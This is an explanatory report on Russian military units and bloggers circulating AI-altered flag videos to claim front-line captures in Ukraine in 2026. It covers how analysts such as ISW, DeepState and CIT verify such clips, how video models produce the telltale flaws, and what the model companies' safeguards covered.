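# Russian military use of AI-faked videos to claim front-line gains in Ukraine

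## What did the Financial Times report?

On 9 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Russian military units and pro-war bloggers were circulating AI-made or AI-altered videos of soldiers in Ukrainian towns that Russia did not hold. A typical clip shows drone footage of a soldier with a Russian flag in a settlement that the army says it has just captured. The newspaper reported dozens of suspect videos and said they had spread from bloggers' channels to those of the Russian Ministry of Defence. Its main example was a clip from Dobropillia, a town in Ukraine's eastern Donetsk province, which the ministry published in October. Ukrainian troops still held positions there when the article came out. Sources close to the Kremlin told the newspaper that commanders exaggerate their gains because President Vladimir Putin is set on winning.

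Much of the evidence was already two months old. It came from *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, a study that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) had published on 10 September 2026. ISW is a US research institute that produces daily assessments and maps of the war.

The description of the article below relies on accounts that other outlets published on 9 and 10 November. The fullest in English is *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site NV. McHardy (2026), in *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories* for the US site the Daily Beast, seems to give the quotations in their original English, while NV's read like translations back from Ukrainian. Журавльов (2026), in *FT* for the Ukrainian site DSnews, and *российские генералы начали показывать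 Путину фейковые победы в Украине* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, include figures that others left out. Dialog.ua's *Источник в Кремле рассказал, как Герасимов обманывает Путина* adds a few details in a jeering tone. The most sober version is *Ruske snage koriste umjetnu inteligenciju za lažno prikazivanje uspjeha na frontu* (2026), which the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna took from the Beta news agency. The accounts agree on the substance, but most are Ukrainian, and some of the headlines are much stronger than the text supports.

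### The war in autumn 2026

Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and by 2026 the front line was moving very slowly. DeepState, a Ukrainian group that keeps a public map of the fighting, measured a Russian gain of 141 square kilometres in April, slightly less than the area of Liechtenstein, after 126 in February, according to the Kyiv Post. ISW estimates that Ukraine recovered about 627 square kilometres in two neighbouring sectors of the south-east between late January and mid-August. UNN reported that ISW put Russia's net gain from January to October at 119 square kilometres, after subtracting land retaken in Ukrainian counterattacks. In September, Putin had claimed a gain of 6,500 square kilometres on national television.

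Russia's priority was the fortress belt, the line of fortified cities in Donetsk Oblast that Ukraine still held, including Sloviansk, Kramatorsk and Druzhkivka. It has been Ukraine's main defensive line in the province since 2014, according to ISW's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*. NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) reports that the Russian formation fighting around Dobropillia also has the main responsibility for encircling the belt from the south-west. A Russian flag over the town would therefore mean that the encirclement was progressing.

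The air war was moving faster. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026) cites a Ukrainian air force count of more than 2,800 jet-powered drones launched by Russia in August. Ukraine was stopping only about 60 percent of them, compared with 90 to 95 percent of older propeller-driven drones. Federalna reported that more than 600,000 people in and around the city of Dnipro had no electricity on 8 November after Russian attacks.

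On the day the Financial Times article appeared, UNN carried reports that the United States had offered Ukraine NATO-style security guarantees and that upcoming talks in Abu Dhabi would not address a ceasefire. With negotiations under way and little ground changing hands, each side had good reason to look like it was winning.

### Front lines, bloggers and deepfakes

The front line, which soldiers call the forward line of own troops, is the furthest line at which an army's forces hold positions, but men from either side may turn up beyond it. Infiltration, the movement of a few soldiers past enemy positions into ground that their side does not control, has become a standard Russian tactic. RBC-Ukraine reported that in 2025, when small Russian groups were slipping past the first Ukrainian positions near Dobropillia, the Ukrainian command in the sector insisted that this was not "control over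 territory" and complained that analysts kept treating it as such. So two soldiers may film a genuine video with a flag in a village that their army does not hold, and an AI-altered video can show soldiers there even if none went.

Most of these clips reach the public through military bloggers, who cover the war on the messaging service Telegram and often have contacts in the army. The Russian ones are mostly pro-war, and some follow particular formations. A blogger called Voin DV, for example, mainly posts footage from the area of Russia's Eastern Grouping of Forces. But not all of them are mouthpieces, and some mock the AI videos as "neural flag-sticking" (McHardy's translation). In October, *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026) reported a Russian blogger's complaint that distorted reports were travelling up the chain of command and giving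 a false picture of the front. More than two weeks later, the Financial Times printed much the same complaint from an unnamed source.

Open-source analysts work from public material such as posted videos, satellite images and official statements. Their basic technique is geolocation, which means finding where a video was filmed by matching what it shows to maps and satellite images. They then judge what the video proves about who holds the place. ISW and DeepState both do this work, as does the Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT), a research group that studies the Russian military. They all depend on what soldiers choose to film and report, and Ukrainian soldiers mislead them too. In August 2025, a Russian breakthrough 15 kilometres deep suddenly appeared on DeepState's map near Dobropillia. It came as a surprise mainly because local Ukrainian units had sent misleading reports, according to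 UNITED24 Media's *Inside Ukraine's Rapid Counteroffensive in Dobropillia Before Facing Russia's Meatgrinder in Pokrovsk*.

A deepfake is video, image or sound made or changed with AI so that it appears to record something that did not happen. In 2022, a crude deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to lay down their weapons. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* calls it the first known Russian use of AI in the war. By late 2025, pro-Russian accounts were spreading clips of men in Ukrainian uniform who wept and begged not to go to the front. One of them had the face of Alexei Gubanov, an exiled Russian YouTuber, according to Prothom Alo's *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*.

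Most of the flag videos use real drone footage of a real village, and only the soldier or the flag is fake. The accurate term for such a clip is "AI-altered", while "AI-generated" describes one that is entirely synthetic. Headlines use "deepfakes" for both.

### What the newspaper found and what it borrowed

The numbers come from ISW, as do the descriptions of soldiers with impossible proportions and flags that vanish into the scenery, and the suggestion that units use the clips to pretend they have met the Kremlin's deadlines. ISW had already counted 35 suspect videos when the Financial Times reported "dozens", and none of the accounts of the newspaper's report mentions a tally of its own.

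The newspaper itself contributed the Dobropillia case and a set of interviews. ISW's count ran from 1 June to 30 August and the ministry published the Dobropillia clip in mid-October, so the clip cannot be one of the 35 that ISW counted. It shows that the practice continued into the autumn, and in an official channel.

Official Russian channels carried suspect videos almost from the start. ISW found such footage on the channels of the Ministry of Defence and the state news agency TASS during the summer, and its references for June, the first month, already include a post by the ministry. Журавльов and UNN, however, both describe the fakes as circulating first among bloggers and only later entering official bulletins. By October the videos were being used to support a bigger claim, the capture of the town of Dobropillia, which Putin himself had announced.

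A more common mistake is to call all 35 videos deepfakes. NV, for example, wrote that ISW had identified "35 distinct deepfake videos". ISW counted at least 35 *suspected* videos, meaning clips with visible signs of AI. It calls at least 10 of these "assessed" because commercial detection software also found with high confidence that someone had altered the footage with AI. Журавльов and UNN reported the two figures separately, and Federalna correctly described the 35 videos as "suspicious".

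The other 25 or so may also be fake, since the software often misses alterations that a trained eye can see. ISW thinks the real total is probably above 35, but only 10 is supported by more than visual judgement.

### Who spoke, and what they could know

Ruslan Leviev, who heads CIT, examined the Dobropillia footage. In one fragment the flag abruptly changes direction in the soldier's hand, and Leviev told the newspaper that neither video compression nor a camera fault could explain this. McHardy quotes him as saying, "No doubt this segment has been manipulated." Leviev is a good witness on what the footage shows. He does not name AI as the tool in the quotation, though it is the obvious candidate after the summer's videos. The flag's movement is also not evidence of who altered the clip or whether anyone at the ministry knew.

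Daniel Mealie leads ISW's geospatial intelligence team, which matches footage to maps, so he is well placed to say how many suspect clips there are and how far beyond the front line they are set. He also told the newspaper that the videos serve a wider campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable, but that individual units and bloggers produce them without a central plan. He infers this from what Russian sources post and when. He may well be right, but he cannot see what orders, if any, were given.

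Dara Massicot, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, expects the false claims to continue because nobody inside Russia is pressing the Kremlin to answer for them. This forecast does not depend on the videos being fake.

Журавльов cites unnamed sources close to the Russian president, but the long quotation that most of the outlets picked up seems to come from one person, whom McHardy describes as familiar with Putin's thinking. This person described a boast being passed up from colonel to general to the General Staff to the commander-in-chief, and said, "By the time they're done reporting they've already retreated." According to the same person, troops are then ordered to attack from ground they no longer hold, and men die as a result. Outsiders can't verify this account or tell how close the speaker is to Putin.

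The quotation also doesn't mention AI or video. It describes an army in which officers exaggerate to their superiors, which they could do without either. Yet UNN's headline describes generals showing Putin AI-edited victories. The Financial Times article, as these outlets relay it, does not establish that Putin has watched any of the clips. Dialog.ua's text is more careful on this point than its headline, reporting only that analysts think such videos could have given Putin unfounded confidence in the army's progress.

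### The Russian response

Neither the Kremlin nor the Ministry of Defence is known to have replied to the article. But Russian officials have said a fair amount about fakes in general, mostly blaming Ukraine.

On 3 July Putin told a meeting of commanders that Kyiv was running a propaganda operation about its own imaginary successes, according to the presidential spokesman, Dmitry Peskov. The state broadcaster Vesti carried the remark in *Путин на совещании с военными говорил о пропагандистской операции Киева* (Мулько, 2026). Two weeks later a Russian army press service accused a Ukrainian assault regiment of publishing an AI-generated video of a Ukrainian flag going up in Kostiantynivka, a city in Donetsk Oblast that Russia claimed to have taken. The evidence, as set out in Lenta.ru's *ВСУ уличили в публикации созданных ИИ фейков о Константиновке* (2026), was that the man with the flag moved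 unnaturally, the soldiers' lips stayed still while they spoke, and someone had lowered the picture quality. Western analysts look for similar signs in Russian clips. The Russian army evidently accepts that AI flag videos exist and that a careful viewer can detect them.

Peskov has commented on related subjects several times without addressing this one. RIA Novosti's *Бороться с фейками со временем будет все сложнее, считает Песков* (2026) reports that he told a youth forum on 27 July that fakes would always stay a step ahead of the technology for detecting them. On the same day, a Russian blogger posted a flag video from the village of Bilyi Kolodiaz that both Russian and Ukrainian sources called AI-altered. On 2 October, Peskov said that presidential staff do not use AI to prepare reports for Putin, according to Vedomosti's *Песков ответил, пользуются ли в администрации президента ИИ для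 докладов Путину* (2026). His answer covered drafting inside the Kremlin but not what the army sends there. On 5 December, when a different Financial Times story cited a former Kremlin official, he advised listening to serving officials instead, according to Lenta.ru's *Песков сделал заявление после публикации со ссылкой на «бывшего чиновника Кремля»* (2026). He would probably have answered a question about November's unnamed sources in a similar way.

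The videos continued after the article was published. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) reports that on 15 November, six days after the article, a Russian blogger posted a clip of a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka that ISW cited as AI-doctored. On 5 December the military analyst Rob Lee said that the Russian command had recently removed the commander of a regiment in the Dobropillia area, and ISW linked the reported dismissal to AI-manipulated videos of advances that never took place. Nobody has confirmed this. According to NV, ISW cautioned that even if it is true, it is unclear whether the army has begun to punish false reporting seriously or has made an example of one officer.

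## How did a flag on video come to count as proof of capture?

Faking a flag video only makes sense if people accept a flag as evidence of capture. By 2026 many did, partly because neither army reported honestly on the front. Russian commanders tend to announce captures early. Ukraine's General Staff announces liberated settlements and repelled attacks but almost never admits a loss, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Where is Ukraine’s front line?* (2025). On 22 November 2025, when Russian troops had nearly overrun the city of Pokrovsk, the General Staff published a map of the sector that seemed to be several months out of date.

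Outsiders such as DeepState, ISW and the Finnish Black Bird Group filled the gap with their own maps, and the first material to reach them is often drone video posted on Telegram. When Russian troops enter a settlement, the first clip that anyone can place on a map often shows soldiers holding a flag among the ruins. Flag clips came to count as proof of capture because they tended to arrive first, when there was little other evidence, though nobody made this a rule. DeepState's co-founder, Roman Pohorilyi, complained to the Kyiv Independent that "all kinds of channels, Russian and Ukrainian," think they can redraw their maps as soon as there is video.

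### From a clip to a line on the map

Mapmakers start by geolocating the clip. Some maps, such as UAControlMap, link their points to the original posts so anyone can check them.

The date can be harder to establish, because genuine footage of the right village may be months old. Snow, leaves and fresh ruins help narrow it down. On 5 September 2026, a Russian source published "archival and doctored footage" as proof that Russia controlled the town of Sviatohirsk, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 7, 2026* (2026). A Russian military blogger replied the same day that Russian forces had no positions in or near the town.

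Mapmakers then have to decide whose soldiers the clip shows. Soldiers from the two sides look much alike in drone footage, so a flag helps to identify them. Mapmakers can also work out who holds a position from who is firing at it, and ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 10, 2026* (2026) has examples from both sides. Russian forces had shelled a trench south-west of the village of Serhiivka, so ISW concluded that Ukrainians held the trench and that there were probably no Russians nearby. Ukrainian forces had struck two Russian soldiers in the north of another village, Zlahoda, so Russians had evidently got that far. Footage like this is often better evidence than a flag, because whoever films a strike is trying to show a hit and reveals who holds the position only by accident.

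The most contentious judgement is whether the soldiers hold the ground or have only reached it. ISW applies standard US military definitions, according to the methodology note in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment*. In their notes to ISW's map of the Ukrainian incursion into Russia's Kursk region, Barros, Mealie and colleagues (2025, *Interactive Map*) explain that the US Army manual's definition of the front line leaves out "small, long-range reconnaissance assets and similar stay-behind forces". They mostly use a separate layer, "assessed advances", for ground inside the Russian front line that Russian forces do not yet control. The same manual defines controlling an area as keeping enough physical influence over it to stop the enemy from using it, a standard that two men with a flag do not meet. The enemy may still be able to shell the area but cannot move ground troops through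 it.

Even these categories were too coarse to show infiltration, so ISW added another layer. In August 2026, ISW (2026) explained that the Russian army was using infiltration to feign a rapid advance while barely moving, and that the new layer separates infiltrated ground from verified advances and from territory under control. The layer is ISW's alternative to the "grey zone", the label that many maps give to everything between the two armies' secure positions. For August 2026, ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 2, 2026* (2026) likewise gave separate figures of 73 square kilometres for the area of Donetsk Oblast that Russian forces had seized and 104 for ground that they had "advanced and infiltrated into".

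ISW's grading is provisional. In its May report, ISW downgraded an area near the village of Novoandriivka that it had marked as seized, after a Ukrainian military observer reported that Russian groups had only infiltrated its southern outskirts. The method can also undercount Ukrainian gains. In September, ISW acknowledged that its figures underestimated likely gains near the town of Lyman until more evidence came in.

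Unlike ISW, DeepState can check flag videos with its sources in Ukrainian units all along the front. When a video appears, Pohorilyi said, his team tries to find out whether the soldiers have dug in, whether they are still alive and whether Russia can reinforce them. According to several Ukrainian commanders, DeepState's updates come two or three days after events, so a flag clip can circulate for that long before DeepState responds.

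Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT) makes the same distinction. In early September 2026 the Russian Ministry of Defence claimed two villages near the town of Orikhiv. The only footage from one of them, Chervona Krynytsia, was a "flag-planting photo op", according to CIT's *Dispatch, Aug. 31-Sep. 3, 2026* (2026), and there was no such footage from the other. CIT treated both as contested. It gave more weight to a video of Russian soldiers throwing mines into dugouts near Mykolaivka, because soldiers who are clearing positions one by one are trying to stay.

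### The case for counting a flag

The pseudonymous analyst delwinstrategy rejects this caution in *The Grey Zone*, arguing that once soldiers raise a flag in a village and no credible sign of the enemy emerges, a mapmaker may legitimately mark the ground as controlled up to the point they reached. The argument uses the same US Army definition of control as ISW, which is denying the enemy the use of the ground. On this view, an army can control ground even when it is exposed to drones or poorly supplied. Drone strikes don't make a whole area contested, just as artillery fire on a position ten kilometres behind the front doesn't. Maps that wait for an army to consolidate its hold will therefore be late in showing real advances. The analyst thinks DeepState was late in this way with the southern suburbs of Kostiantynivka, and attributes the omissions partly to DeepState's political alignment.

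It's a reasonable argument, and it guards against ISW's side misstating what the doctrine requires. Its weak point is the condition that no sign of the enemy emerges. Pro-Ukrainian mapmakers avoid showing individual Ukrainian positions for security reasons, and ISW does not map the location of Ukrainian units at all. Two Ukrainians hiding in a village cellar may leave no public trace. The rule therefore works best where both sides film freely, and delwinstrategy does not apply it mechanically. When footage in January 2026 showed Russian flags at several points in the village of Ternuvate, delwinstrategy would have marked only the open fields to the south as Russian and left the village grey, since Ukrainians might still be contesting it. In the same post, delwinstrategy warns that flag footage may be staged, manipulated or misdated, and cites photoshopped and recycled images of Pokrovsk from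 a Ukrainian unit called Skala.

As a compromise, the independent mapmaker WarMapper now marks "forward operating areas" wherever hostile troops are active, however precarious their presence, and takes longer than before to confirm that they occupy a place, as described in *Ukraine maps are back*. That seems sensible when units come and go. But a flag video can still change a careful map, because the forward area extends to the furthest known Russian advance, and a single convincing video may be the only evidence of that advance.

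### Real flags, false captures

The tactic grew out of a change in how the Russian army attacks. By 2025 Ukraine was short of infantry and its positions were far apart, while drones made it very dangerous to gather troops and vehicles for a large assault. The Russian army turned instead to infiltration by groups of one to three soldiers. ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* calls the result a "pointillist frontline", in which the two armies' positions are scattered among each other.

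ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 31, 2025* (2025) dates the change to June 2025 and describes infiltration and flag-raisings together as ways to make gains and to claim them falsely. A soldier who has slipped through to the middle of a village has done something militarily useful, and he can also unfurl a flag for a drone to film. Unfurling the flag takes a minute and reveals his position to Ukrainian drone operators in the area.

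Russia used flag footage to exaggerate its gains in Kupiansk, a city in Kharkiv Oblast. On 30 August 2025 the chief of the Russian General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, claimed that Russian forces had taken about half of the city. Even pro-Russian Telegram channels quickly contradicted him, according to Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Sept. 1-5, 2025* (2025). On 3 September the Russian Ministry of Defence posted drone footage as confirmation. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 3, 2025* (2025) traced the footage to four points in the north, north-west and centre of the city, where lone soldiers were walking with a Russian flag. *DeepState analyses Russian attempts to penetrate Kupiansk* (Hlushchenko, 2025) quotes DeepState as acknowledging that one of the soldiers had "wandered around freely" in the city centre.

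The footage came from Kupiansk, and Russians had reached the centre, so a mapmaker who checked only the location would have found nothing wrong. The error was to infer from four points that Russia held half the city. CIT saw groups of two or three men in the videos and thought it highly likely that Ukrainian forces had since struck all or nearly all of them. Russia later claimed the whole of Kupiansk, and in December Ukraine retook most of it.

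Ukraine did the same thing on 6 November 2025, when soldiers of its 425th Assault Regiment drove into the contested part of Pokrovsk and planted a flag on the council building. The Kyiv Independent thought the operation put narrative ahead of military logic. Pohorilyi cited the episode as an example of his group's objectivity. He said the flag had gone up in the grey zone and Russian troops attacked there the next day.

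Over the winter, the Russian videos changed from short single clips to edited montages of footage from many places. A simpler kind of fake may also have appeared. On 14 January 2026 Vladyslav Voloshyn, a spokesman for Ukraine's Southern Defence Forces, said that a Russian unit in the Oleksandrivka sector was sending its headquarters videos of supposed advances that it had filmed far behind its own lines. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia stages fake frontline videos to exaggerate battlefield gains* (2026) reports that he was relying on intelligence data, but it does not name the unit or identify a clip, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

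Voloshyn also said that distorted Russian reporting was aimed mainly at foreign researchers, who give priority to claims with photographs or video. That explanation fits the flag raids he described in the same statement much better than the rear-area videos. The unit in his story spared its men the journey by filming in a different village, and geolocation would expose such a clip as soon as somebody published it and tried to match the landscape. It could only fool a headquarters that does not check or does not want to.

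### When did AI enter?

There are three competing dates, from May, June and July 2026, and two of them come from the same institute.

On 10 May ISW wrote that in the preceding days it had seen more and more AI-generated footage of Russian forces raising flags in several sectors. Much of it had come out just before Russia's Victory Day on 9 May, and ISW thought it might be a substitute for advances the army had failed to make by then.

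One clip from about that time purported to show soldiers of Ukraine's 81st Airmobile Brigade surrendering and raising a Russian flag in Pyskunivka, a village in Donetsk Oblast. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, called it synthetic. Khomenko writes in *Russia Turns to AI-Made “Victory Videos” as Battlefield Gains in Ukraine Stall* that the Center said AI had generated the soldiers' address to the camera, while the Kyiv Post reported that the Center considered all the footage fabricated. Neither account includes technical evidence, and the Center is not neutral. But Russia's own later statements also count against the clip, since Gerasimov announced the capture of Pyskunivka on 27 August, more than three months after the flag had supposedly gone up there.

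However, ISW wrote in its September study that it "first observed AI-altered flag waving videos on June 11, 2026" and counted at least eight suspected ones that month. The study cites the May report as one of the sources for a sentence about real flag-raisings, but ISW does not explain the discrepancy.

Different definitions may explain the inconsistency. The May report describes footage *created* with AI, and the Center says the Pyskunivka clip was of this kind, with invented soldiers making an invented speech. The June date is for *AI-altered* flag videos, which start from real footage. If ISW chose its words carefully, Russian sources were posting AI-generated flag scenes by early May and had moved on to the more deceptive altered footage by 11 June. But the study often uses the two terms together, with little distinction between them. Alternatively, ISW may have reviewed the May clips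 by a stricter standard and dropped them. The first explanation seems more likely, but it's a guess.

The clip from Bilyi Kolodiaz that appeared on 27 July was not the first of its type. ISW had been counting such videos since June and had already recorded at least four suspected or assessed ones from Kostiantynivka, all from 3 and 4 July. GeoConfirmed, an open-source project that geolocates war footage, described the Bilyi Kolodiaz clip as the first case of AI simulating a Russian capture of territory, according to The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains*.

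The Insider gives a reason to doubt that Bilyi Kolodiaz came first. It quotes a 23 July post from a Russian pro-war channel, Donetskaya Pekhota ("Donetsk Infantry"), which said that a commander in the Southern Military District had hidden his losses of ground by sending his superiors videos of flags in more and more settlements. He then got careless and submitted one in which the soldier's feet did not touch the ground. The channel did not publish the video, so the story is unverified, but it appeared four days before the Bilyi Kolodiaz clip. That clip was probably the first case GeoConfirmed could document, rather than the first to occur. A cautious chronology would have AI-made flag scenes appearing by early May, though public evidence for this is thin, and AI-altered ones by 11 June.

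### What AI changed

To make the flag videos of 2025, soldiers had to reach the village on foot, and many died on the way or soon after filming. Russia could therefore exaggerate its gains only as far as a few men could get. ISW found that the newer videos show soldiers with flags in places that no Russian had infiltrated. The underlying drone footage usually does come from the claimed settlement, so the geolocation matches and the makers, unlike the unit in Voloshyn's story, can show the correct village while staying at a safe distance.

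AI-faked videos therefore exploit a different step in the mapmakers' work. At Kupiansk, Russia tried to exploit the last step, in which analysts judge whether troops hold a place or have only reached it. Analysts learned to respond by marking such ground as infiltrated or contested. Even those cautious labels are wrong if the soldier in the video doesn't exist.

Analysts also can't dismiss a clip just because it comes from far beyond the front line. ISW found a Russian blogger crediting one brigade with taking villages more than 10 kilometres ahead of it. That would have sounded absurd a few years ago, but according to Meduza's *Russia and Ukraine are sending assault groups deep behind enemy lines* (2026), assault groups on both sides now sometimes go deeper and try to get there unseen.

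A real soldier who raises a flag risks appearing later in footage of a Ukrainian strike, which can't happen to an AI-generated one. But the lack of a strike video proves little in any single case, because Ukrainian drones also miss some real soldiers.

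## How are the fake videos made?

According to ISW, the makers of the flag videos use publicly available video models to add a soldier and a flag to real drone footage. These models produce a scene from a written description or from reference material the user supplies.

### What a video model does

A video model learns from a very large collection of captioned clips. Most current models use a method called diffusion. During training, engineers add random noise to real clips until nothing in them is recognisable, and the model learns to remove the noise a little at a time. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's description. The result looks like the kind of footage the model trained on, but the model doesn't calculate how wind moves a flag or where a man's weight falls.

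Users can give AI video models images and video as well as text. OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*, a guide for software developers, describes how Sora, the US company's video model, could generate a scene from text alone, animate a still image by using it as the first frame, or change one thing in an existing video while keeping the composition. Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, accepts text, images, sound and video, according to The Keyword (2026).

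The methods differ in how much of the real place they preserve. A village generated from text will not match any satellite image. If the model starts from a still image of a real place, the opening view is real, but the model has to make up whatever comes into view when the camera moves. Editing real footage preserves the most, especially when the change is small, such as adding one soldier to a wide drone shot. ISW does not report which method was used for particular clips. Some makers may also have pasted a generated figure into the footage with ordinary editing software.

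### Why the soldiers look wrong

Besides the badly proportioned soldiers and vanishing flags, ISW lists inconsistent shadows and figures that suddenly disappear. It doesn't explain the errors, but the way these models work suggests some reasons.

Compression makes small figures hard for video models to generate accurately. To save computing power, many models work on a smaller version of the picture, in which one set of numbers represents a block of pixels, often eight by eight. A soldier who is 40 pixels tall in a drone shot is then only five blocks tall, which leaves little room for the details of his head, body, legs and rifle. The model also has no measurement of the drone's height, so it estimates his size from the people in its training clips, most of whom probably appear at eye level and much closer. This would help explain the giant soldiers that gave UNITED24 Media's *Five-Meter-Tall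 Russians Go to War* its title.

Flags are hard for AI video models to generate because cloth keeps changing shape. The folds depend on the wind and on where they were a moment earlier. A model has only learned how flags tend to look from one frame to the next, but it must track the same piece of cloth as the stripes bend, overlap and pass in front of a roof. OpenAI wrote in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that object permanence, the continued existence of things that are out of sight, "emerged" in the first Sora as training grew. Nobody programmed it as a rule, so a flag may disappear from one frame to the next.

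A soldier standing on the ground must have feet that meet the surface and a shadow that starts at the feet and points the same way as every other shadow. A model that generates a whole scene can also generate lighting that fits the soldier, but a soldier inserted into real drone footage has to match the recorded sunlight, on rubble whose exact shape the model can only estimate. An error in that estimate may explain the floating soldier in the Donetskaya Pekhota story.

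However, these faults come only from the fakes that people caught. ISW infers from them that the models still struggle to produce convincing soldiers, but it probably would not have counted a clip with no visible fault. According to OpenAI, Sora 2 was already more physically accurate than earlier systems. There is no reason to expect its successors to keep making the same mistakes.

### How editing hides the faults

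The makers seem to know the videos' weak points. ISW found that they zoom and pan so that the soldier is visible only briefly, which gives viewers less time to notice a mistake. They also cut between a close-up of a soldier waving a flag and a wide view of the settlement, so that the two look like one scene. This technique needs very little AI. The wide view may be genuine, and the close-up could in principle show a real soldier somewhere else.

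Zooms and cuts are not suspicious in themselves, because drone operators zoom in on whatever interests them and army press teams cut their footage to make it watchable. A jerky clip is still a reason to look more closely at the soldier in it.

The makers also mix true and false scenes in montages. A viewer who checks one scene and finds it authentic is more likely to believe the others. One montage, posted on 14 August, supposedly showed Russian soldiers still holding settlements that Ukraine had retaken. According to ISW, detection software found with high confidence that AI had altered the scenes from six of them, and geolocation placed other suspect footage in five more. Analysts have to examine such montages scene by scene, because a single verdict of "real" or "fake" would be misleading.

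ISW infers that Russian sources probably film frontline settlements specifically for use with AI models, but drones film the front so constantly that many units would have suitable footage anyway. A Russian blogger, Anatoliy Radov, suggested that the Bilyi Kolodiaz clip began as a video in a private chat used by the unit's commander.

In a September BBC News Ukraine report relayed by NV, sources in the Ukrainian military command said that infiltration was still the main Russian tactic. When a Russian unit can't get even a small assault group into a settlement, they said, it uses AI to "draw" soldiers into footage of the place. The sources belong to one side in the war, but their account fits the clips, many of which are used to claim villages well beyond the front line.

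### Why geolocation finds nothing wrong

Geolocation relies on fixed features, such as a road junction, a row of roofs or the bend of a tree line. These are easy to match in drone footage because it shows them from above, as a satellite image does. In an AI-altered clip, these features are real, so the match is correct, as ISW found for both suspected and assessed clips. But the soldier in the clip does not appear on the satellite image, so the match cannot show whether he was there.

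Once an analyst had established where and when a video was filmed, it used to be fairly safe to assume that one camera had recorded the man and the village together. AI now makes it easy to add a man to real drone footage of a village. Checking the date won't reveal this if the footage is recent, because all the clues to the date are in the background.

ISW found several Russian bloggers who published maps or reference points that help viewers geolocate their altered clips. Such details normally help people check a claim, but here they confirm only the location, which is real. A viewer who checks it may think he has also confirmed the capture.

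ISW concludes that geolocation can't establish whether such a scene is authentic, and that analysts must examine the soldiers and flags instead. The most useful details connect the soldier to the place, such as his shadow or the way a wall hides part of his body. Geolocation still shows how far beyond the front line he is supposed to be standing. It can also lead analysts to other footage of the same street, which may show it empty or with Ukrainians in it.

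### Did the makers use Sora and Seedance?

ISW reports that commercial detection software traced the assessed clips to Sora and Seedance. ISW does not name the software or say how many clips came from each model. In its study, "high confidence" applies only to the finding that the clips were altered, not to which model was used.

Identifying which model made a video is harder than detecting that the video is synthetic. Attribution tools look for faint patterns that each model leaves in the pixels and in the changes between frames. *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that most existing tools sort every clip into a fixed list of known sources. Unless such a tool has a category for unknown models, it will attribute a clip from an unlisted model to the wrong source. Cheng's group built a system that compares each clip with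 reference samples, so users can add new models without retraining it. With very few samples per source, the system ranked the right source first in about 33 percent of cases, averaged over real video and eight models, which was slightly better than any other method in the same test.

Detection tools do much better on videos from models they have trained on. *SAGA* (Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) tested a system on 19 video models. The system told real from synthetic video with 99.9 percent accuracy and, in the main setting, identified the exact source 95 percent of the time. It identified Sora as the source only 73 percent of the time. That figure is rough, because all the Sora results in the paper are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the test contained as few as 15 Sora clips. The test used older models and did not include Seedance.

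The flag videos are also harder to attribute than the clips in these tests. Kundu and colleagues warn that video compression can obscure or destroy the traces that distinguish one model from another, and a clip taken from Telegram has usually been compressed at least once. The test clips were either entirely real or entirely synthetic, while a flag video may be real except for one small figure. The software behind ISW's finding may be better than these research systems, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing which software it is or how it performed in tests, so the two names are only leads for now.

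The dates raise further doubts about Sora. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the product, which was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The website and app closed on 26 April, as OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* confirms. Anyone who used Sora for the clips that ISW counted from June onwards must have made the footage before the closure or reached the model through its API, which lets other companies' software use it.

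The second route was open all summer. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the Sora API available through third party platforms until September?*, a user who had been using Sora through other companies' websites complained of errors, and another replied that the API itself was still working. So the attribution to Sora could be correct, though a Russian user would have needed an intermediary or a disguised connection, because OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia.

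When ISW published its study on 10 September, OpenAI had not yet closed the video API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 24 September as the shutdown date and listed no replacement. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the Sora 2 models and the video API shut down that day.

The fakes continued with the Dobropillia clip in October and, in November, the artillery clip that Katola described. ISW had predicted that the makers would switch to Seedance or other models, possibly including ones developed by the Russian government. They could also use models that anyone can download and run on their own computer, since no company can cut off access to those. Sora may also return, since The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October that OpenAI was considering bringing it back.

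### What the companies do to prevent it

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, published with the model in September 2025, lists misleading videos among the risks. But OpenAI's filters mainly targeted other content. According to the company's developer guide, the API refused to generate real people, rejected images that contained human faces and blocked copyrighted characters. Aerial footage of a ruined village contains none of these, and a soldier who appears only 40 pixels tall has no recognisable face. The rule most likely to have hindered the video makers allowed only approved customers to upload their own video for editing.

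The other safeguard is labeling. OpenAI put a visible moving watermark on videos from the Sora app, but someone who is already cutting and zooming the footage can crop out or blur the watermark.

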